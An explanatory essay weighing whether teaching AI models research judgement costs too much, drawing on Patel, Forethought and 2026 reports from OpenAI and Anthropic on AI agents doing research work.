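If a company caught up just as quickly without training on any leading model's answers, that would be strong evidence against Patel. If companies with the same collected answers but quite different methods ended up with equally good models, that would support him. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check either. The Slowrun is a partial test, because everyone trains on the same text. Better methods and more computation tripled its multiplier in two months, so methods can matter a great deal when nobody can get more data.

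## The cost of training an AI to do a junior researcher's work

A junior researcher who can write the code for an experiment still has to learn which experiments are worth running and when to distrust a result. People usually learn this in a few years with a mentor's help. For an AI model, the same step could be very expensive:

1. Junior researchers become senior ones through a few projects with feedback.
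2. Models need many more examples than people to improve by the same amount.
3. Examples of research take a long time to produce, cost a lot and are hard to grade.
4. Training a model from junior to senior level may therefore cost too much.

Most of this argument comes from Patel's essays. A company can train one model and then run thousands of copies, which weakens the conclusion. But copies can't make a long experiment finish sooner, and some of what researchers learn is useful on only one project.

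### The practice behind research judgement

A researcher can get a lot of practice from a few projects. Suppose a doctoral student finishes four projects in four years and runs ten small experiments a week for 50 weeks a year. That makes 2,000 experiments, and the student learns from each one whether a guess was right. The student also reads papers, watches colleagues make mistakes and hears a supervisor's objections.

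According to *Does AI speed up research?*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks the ability to ask good research questions, which researchers call taste, depends most on training data and sample efficiency. He divides taste into quick intuition and explicit ways of thinking about a problem. He thinks senior researchers have better taste partly because they have seen more results.

Even so, 2,000 results are very few for machine learning. Thinking Machines Lab used 320,000 attempts to train a model on competition mathematics, where a computer can check each answer instantly. People do seem to learn more judgement from each result, so the first step of the argument mostly holds.

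### How many examples a model would need

A model also starts with background knowledge, since it has read far more published research than any student. How many more examples it needs depends on how much of the skill it already has. In finetuning experiments, some tasks took a few dozen examples and others thousands.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include at least one success 96 percent of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 6 percent of batches will include one, and the model will learn nothing from most of the computation. A company then has to pay experts to show the model how to do the work.

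Published text leaves out much of what an AI researcher knows. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), and all of them expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The report found that many details of organising large training runs don't appear in training data, although it was unclear how serious an obstacle this would be. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste. It suggests that if training on one kind of task continues to help little with others, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

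Models have been getting better at some research decisions. Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what its researchers had done. According to gentic.news, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. However, The Decoder reports that the test used 129 moments when researchers had taken a detour. Their choices had turned out badly, so a model could suggest something better without having better judgment in general. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64 percent, but it doesn't show how much research data it required.

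### Which experiments a model can practise on

A model can practise AI research more easily than the work of most professions. Many experiments produce a number, such as a loss on unseen text, and the model can repeat them on the same data with the same code. Forethought also points out that AI companies have full access to the work they are trying to automate. When a model does a research task badly, its developers can study what went wrong and write demonstrations, marking schemes or practice tasks to correct the problem.

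In the Dwarkesh Podcast's follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. He thinks this explains why models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. A thousand agents working on code can each have their own copy of the program. A computer can easily check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour.

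Research on small neural networks is grindable in this sense, but no company can repeat a months-long training run of the largest networks 64 times to find out which decision mattered.

A good score also doesn't guarantee good research. For example, the reported benefit of training on cellular automata disappeared in one experiment when other researchers gave the ordinary model better starting values. An automatic grader that compared the two models' losses would have rewarded the original result. To teach a model to question whether its baseline is too weak, a company would need graders who notice such problems, and their time is expensive.

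### What the training would cost

Suppose that a company collects T practice tasks. For each task, an expert spends h hours, at w dollars an hour, writing the task, a worked solution and a marking scheme. The model then makes r attempts at c dollars each. If n copies of the trained model use the skill, the training cost per copy is

T × (h × w + r × c) / n

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. If each of 2,000 tasks needs 20 hours of expert time at $150 an hour and 64 attempts at $50 each, the expert time costs $6 million and the attempts cost $6.4 million, for a total of $12.4 million. By comparison, mentoring one junior researcher takes 300 hours of a senior colleague's time at the same rate, or $45,000.

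Training the model is cheaper than mentoring people if at least 276 copies would each do work that the company would otherwise have to mentor a person to do. If the model could learn from 20 tasks instead of 2,000, the total cost would be $124,000, and three copies would be enough.

| Invented case | Training cost | Copies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | $124,000 | 3 |
| 2,000 tasks | $12.4 million | 276 |
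| 2,000 tasks, and an expert spends half an hour grading each attempt | $22 million | 489 |
| 2,000 tasks, and each attempt costs $4,400 | $569 million | 12,649 |

The last row shows the cost if every attempt includes a serious experiment. One of the record results in the Slowrun competition took 2,200 hours on an H100 processor, which would cost $4,400 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Experiments can therefore add much more to the total cost than experts do.

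A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency would let a small team train a model for its own use. It would make less difference to a large AI company, which can spread the cost over many agents. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. $12.4 million divided among that many agents is about $413 each, though they wouldn't all need the same skill.

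Patel accepts this reasoning. He writes that companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model and still make money, because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training, but a model can be trained on those programs once and then used by everybody. He therefore expects companies to succeed with tasks that are common across an industry.

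The formula leaves out the cost of running the copies, which may matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, over three times the invented cost of mentoring someone. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

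Extra copies also become less useful as they compete for the same computers. Forethought roughly assumes that research labour and computing power each account for half of software progress, so ten times as much labour would speed up progress about threefold. At that rate, 276 copies would achieve only about 17 times as much as one. The same would be true of 276 people, but a company may not need that many researchers with the same skill.

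### What copying can't spread

Waiting time is the hardest part of training to reduce by running attempts in parallel. In reinforcement learning, a model can make thousands of attempts at once, but the results have to come in before its weights can be updated for the next round. If training takes 100 updates, the experiments take 12.5 days when each lasts three hours and 25 years when each lasts three months. Running more attempts before each update might reduce the number of updates, but probably not to the few that would fit into a normal career.

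In a follow-up essay, Patel makes the same point about winning court cases, building businesses and running election campaigns. The outcome may come months or years later, and nobody can rerun the events thousands of times to find out which action helped. AI research partly avoids this problem because small experiments often predict the results of large ones. But those predictions can be far off, and some judgement about very large training runs probably comes only from doing them.

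Skills can also go out of date before the savings from them cover the cost of training. In the invented example, suppose research methods change so much that the company has to repeat the full $12.4 million of training every year, for a total of $62 million over five years. If keeping a mentored researcher up to date costs $5,000 a year after the first, the company would spend $65,000 per person over the same period. The break-even point would rise from 276 copies to 954. This is a pessimistic case, because a model would probably keep part of its old skill, as people do.

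Teaching knowledge of a particular project costs even more per copy, because few copies can use it. If 20 practice tasks concern one team's unusual data and only one copy works with that team, the whole $124,000 is spent on that copy. Patel's examples of such knowledge include how an organisation's systems fit together, how to work with its staff, and what tends to go wrong. He argues that one working session can contain enough information for a person to learn from but too little to update a model's weights usefully.

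Patel's best example is Cursor Tab, a coding tool that suggests edits and learns from which ones its users accept. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Patel hasn't seen a product that learns different things for different users in this way. The apparent lack of such products is good evidence that companies find this kind of learning difficult, though privacy and the cost of keeping a separate version for each customer could also explain it.

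A model can instead keep project knowledge in its prompt, where it learns much more efficiently than through gradient descent, but this takes a lot of memory. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes of keys and values for every token in its prompt, so a 200,000-token manual takes up about 64 gigabytes. In pretraining, the model's weights could store only about 0.075 bits per token, less than a thirty-millionth as much. Six months of a team's work therefore won't fit into a prompt, and training the model on it by gradient descent loses most of the detail.

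Distillation could be a middle option. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work with someone for a week and, if that person approves of the result, transfer what it learned to its weights. He also suggests having a model build simulations of a customer's work and practise in them, but he calls this much more speculative, since a whole workplace is far harder to simulate than a board game.

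OpenAI's experience suggests that project knowledge is less of a barrier when people have written it down. Staff there say that coding agents are excellent at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems. Details of those systems are presumably absent from public text, and a new employee often has to ask somebody about them. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. These are anecdotes from a company with an interest in telling them, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents acquired the knowledge.

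### Spending on expert data

AI companies already pay for expert work on a large scale. Patel says the firms that supply it earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a marketplace for qualified experts, was taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and that Surge AI was taking in around $1 billion. It also cites reports that OpenAI, through a programme called Project Mercury, paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI training.

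At $6 million of expert time per skill, as in the invented example, $3 billion in revenue would pay for 500 skills a year. The real number would be lower, because the revenue also covers the firms' margins, non-expert work, and work for customers other than AI companies. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* puts the number of people working full time on training data for language models at more than 25,000. Many of them review cases where a model failed and suggest better answers.

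This spending is consistent with Patel's view that every skill takes a lot of data. But companies would also buy expert data if each skill took only a hundred examples, since they want models to learn a great many skills. Deciding between these explanations would require published results on how a model's performance on one kind of professional work changes as the number of expert examples grows. The spending also shows that companies expect to make the money back, which weakens the claim that training costs too much.

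### What AI systems did in research in 2026

Evidence about what AI systems can already do is easier to find than evidence about how they learn. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of human labour.

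The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

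Success rates generally rose from January to July, but better models, clearer instructions or a different choice of tasks could explain the increase. A human intern who needed help with a task in January would usually need less help with a similar one in February. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the agents improved in that way or needed the same corrections in every session. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

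Anthropic uses a different measure, also based on its own records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

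The fast increase is weak evidence of learning on the job. Anthropic released new models during those months, including Claude Opus 5, so the improvement could come entirely from replacing one model with a more skilled one. The company based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents, which are better evidence of how people and AI divided the work than of whether the research was good. Outside evaluators may be able to check this, since Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give them access similar to its employees'.

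Staff surveys are even less reliable. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had criticised an earlier Anthropic report's survey evidence because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, mentions CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models had a success rate of about 20 percent in 2024 and had nearly solved the whole test fifteen months later. Reproducing a known result is useful junior work, but someone else has already chosen the question and found an experiment that answers it.

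In another Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. According to gentic.news, the agents closed 97 percent of a measured performance gap at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers closed about 23 percent. That is less than half the hypothetical cost of mentoring one person. However, the agents could test one idea after another against a numerical target. The result shows that they can be very good at this kind of research, but not that they would choose a good problem or learn faster from the next one.

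The best outside evidence comes from open-ended work without such a target. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. R&D World reports that Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgement or become stuck on an early idea.

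Two cases are limited evidence, and several features of the study may have made the agents look worse. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew that a machine had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Members of the core team also disclosed that they had publicly argued AI systems are unlikely to start rapidly improving themselves soon. A junior researcher with the same questions would probably have received comments on a draft and a chance to revise it. The study tested the agents without that feedback, so it shows little about how much they would have learned from it.

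Researchers could measure learning on the job by giving an agent and a new employee the same series of projects with the same comments from a mentor. If the employee's work improved by the fifth project and the agent's did not, that would support the upskilling argument more directly than any of these results.

### Different conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes and the writer Yarrow Bouchard both think that current methods lack something fundamental that people have. Byrnes expects that much better algorithms are possible and guesses that a single consumer graphics processor could run, and even train, an AI with human abilities. He says he bases this guess mainly on how much computing the brain does, and only partly on sample efficiency. If he is right, progress could be very sudden once someone finds the missing method.

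Bouchard thinks human-level AI isn't near because nobody knows how to close the gap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly. It lists six problems, including data efficiency, continual learning, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, since models now learn some puzzle games in fewer moves than people, which they couldn't do at the beginning of 2026. It is more plausible for continual learning, at least for knowledge that each user needs to teach a model separately.

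Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a quicker route. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI might fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and gave a median date of around 2033 for AI that learns to outperform people at any job. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of largely automating AI research at about 25 percent within four years and 50 percent within eight.

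AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first. It is the work they understand best, their researchers are among the highest-paid employees anywhere, and many of their leaders expect automated research to speed up everything else. Greenblatt roughly estimates that OpenAI was already using about three quarters of its computing power for experiments and training, and the rest to serve customers. He thinks that if AI could do the research, companies might leave very little computing power for customers.

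Patel likewise says that, for jobs full of unfamiliar problems, the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether this will work. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will complement their work.

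### Could inefficient learners discover efficient learning?

Forethought thinks that an efficient learning algorithm that AI researchers developed on mathematics and coding would probably work for other jobs too. It points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero can master both games. Collecting the data for such an algorithm would be fairly easy. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would cover more than 300 years of experience in that job.

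This answers the objection that companies would need millions of examples for every job, but it doesn't show how they would first get AIs that are good at research. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay that step. It therefore disagrees with Patel less than it seems to, and the cost of teaching research judgement matters to both.

A researcher doesn't need to learn efficiently to discover an efficient learning method. Evolution produced the human brain through an enormous number of trials, and in Rabinowitz's experiments, slow gradient descent produced networks that learned new regression problems quickly. Such a search needs many attempts and an easy way to tell which ones are better. The Slowrun competition shows that such a test is possible for sample efficiency. Forethought notes that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so running more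 experiments takes more computation but no more data.

The difficulty is trusting the scores. Suppose AI agents test 10,000 ideas, of which ten work, and 1 percent of the others pass by mistake. About 110 ideas will pass, and only ten of them will be good. A second independent test would reduce the bad ones to about one. Retesting is easy when experiments need little compute, but it doesn't help if every test has the same flaw. A method that works only on small networks would pass every test run on small networks, and a method that only makes up for a badly tuned baseline would pass every test that uses that baseline. Somebody has to notice the flaw, which takes the kind of judgement that models have the least data to learn from.

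A commenter on Forethought's article made a related objection, that researchers have to keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising as a field changes, and there are few examples of anything new to learn from. The commenter therefore saw a good chance that AI couldn't rapidly accelerate AI research until it learned about as efficiently as people. Forethought expects AI systems to make up for learning less efficiently with greater speed, more knowledge and many more copies, while people continue to do the parts of research with little data.

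It does expect new ideas to cause delays, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. A design that an AI invented would start with none of these, and a few papers might not be enough for a model to learn to use it well. The AI could write a large body of practice material, but that takes time and computation.

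Forethought argues that a lack of human-made data would slow progress, but that progress would still speed up. In its example, one advance would take four months and the next one month without this problem. If the lack of data makes each take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster. The argument depends on the problem slowing each advance by a similar factor. If the second advance took six times as long because its ideas were further from anything people had written about, both would take six months. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time, but it has no measurements to support that estimate.

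AI companies could start measuring this extra data requirement now by training a model only on text from before some important technique appeared, giving it the original paper, and measuring how much practice it needed before it could use the technique as well as older ones. If a few hundred generated examples were enough, Forethought's case would be much stronger. If the model needed something close to the millions of pages that people later wrote about the technique, automated researchers built on it would have trouble using their own discoveries.
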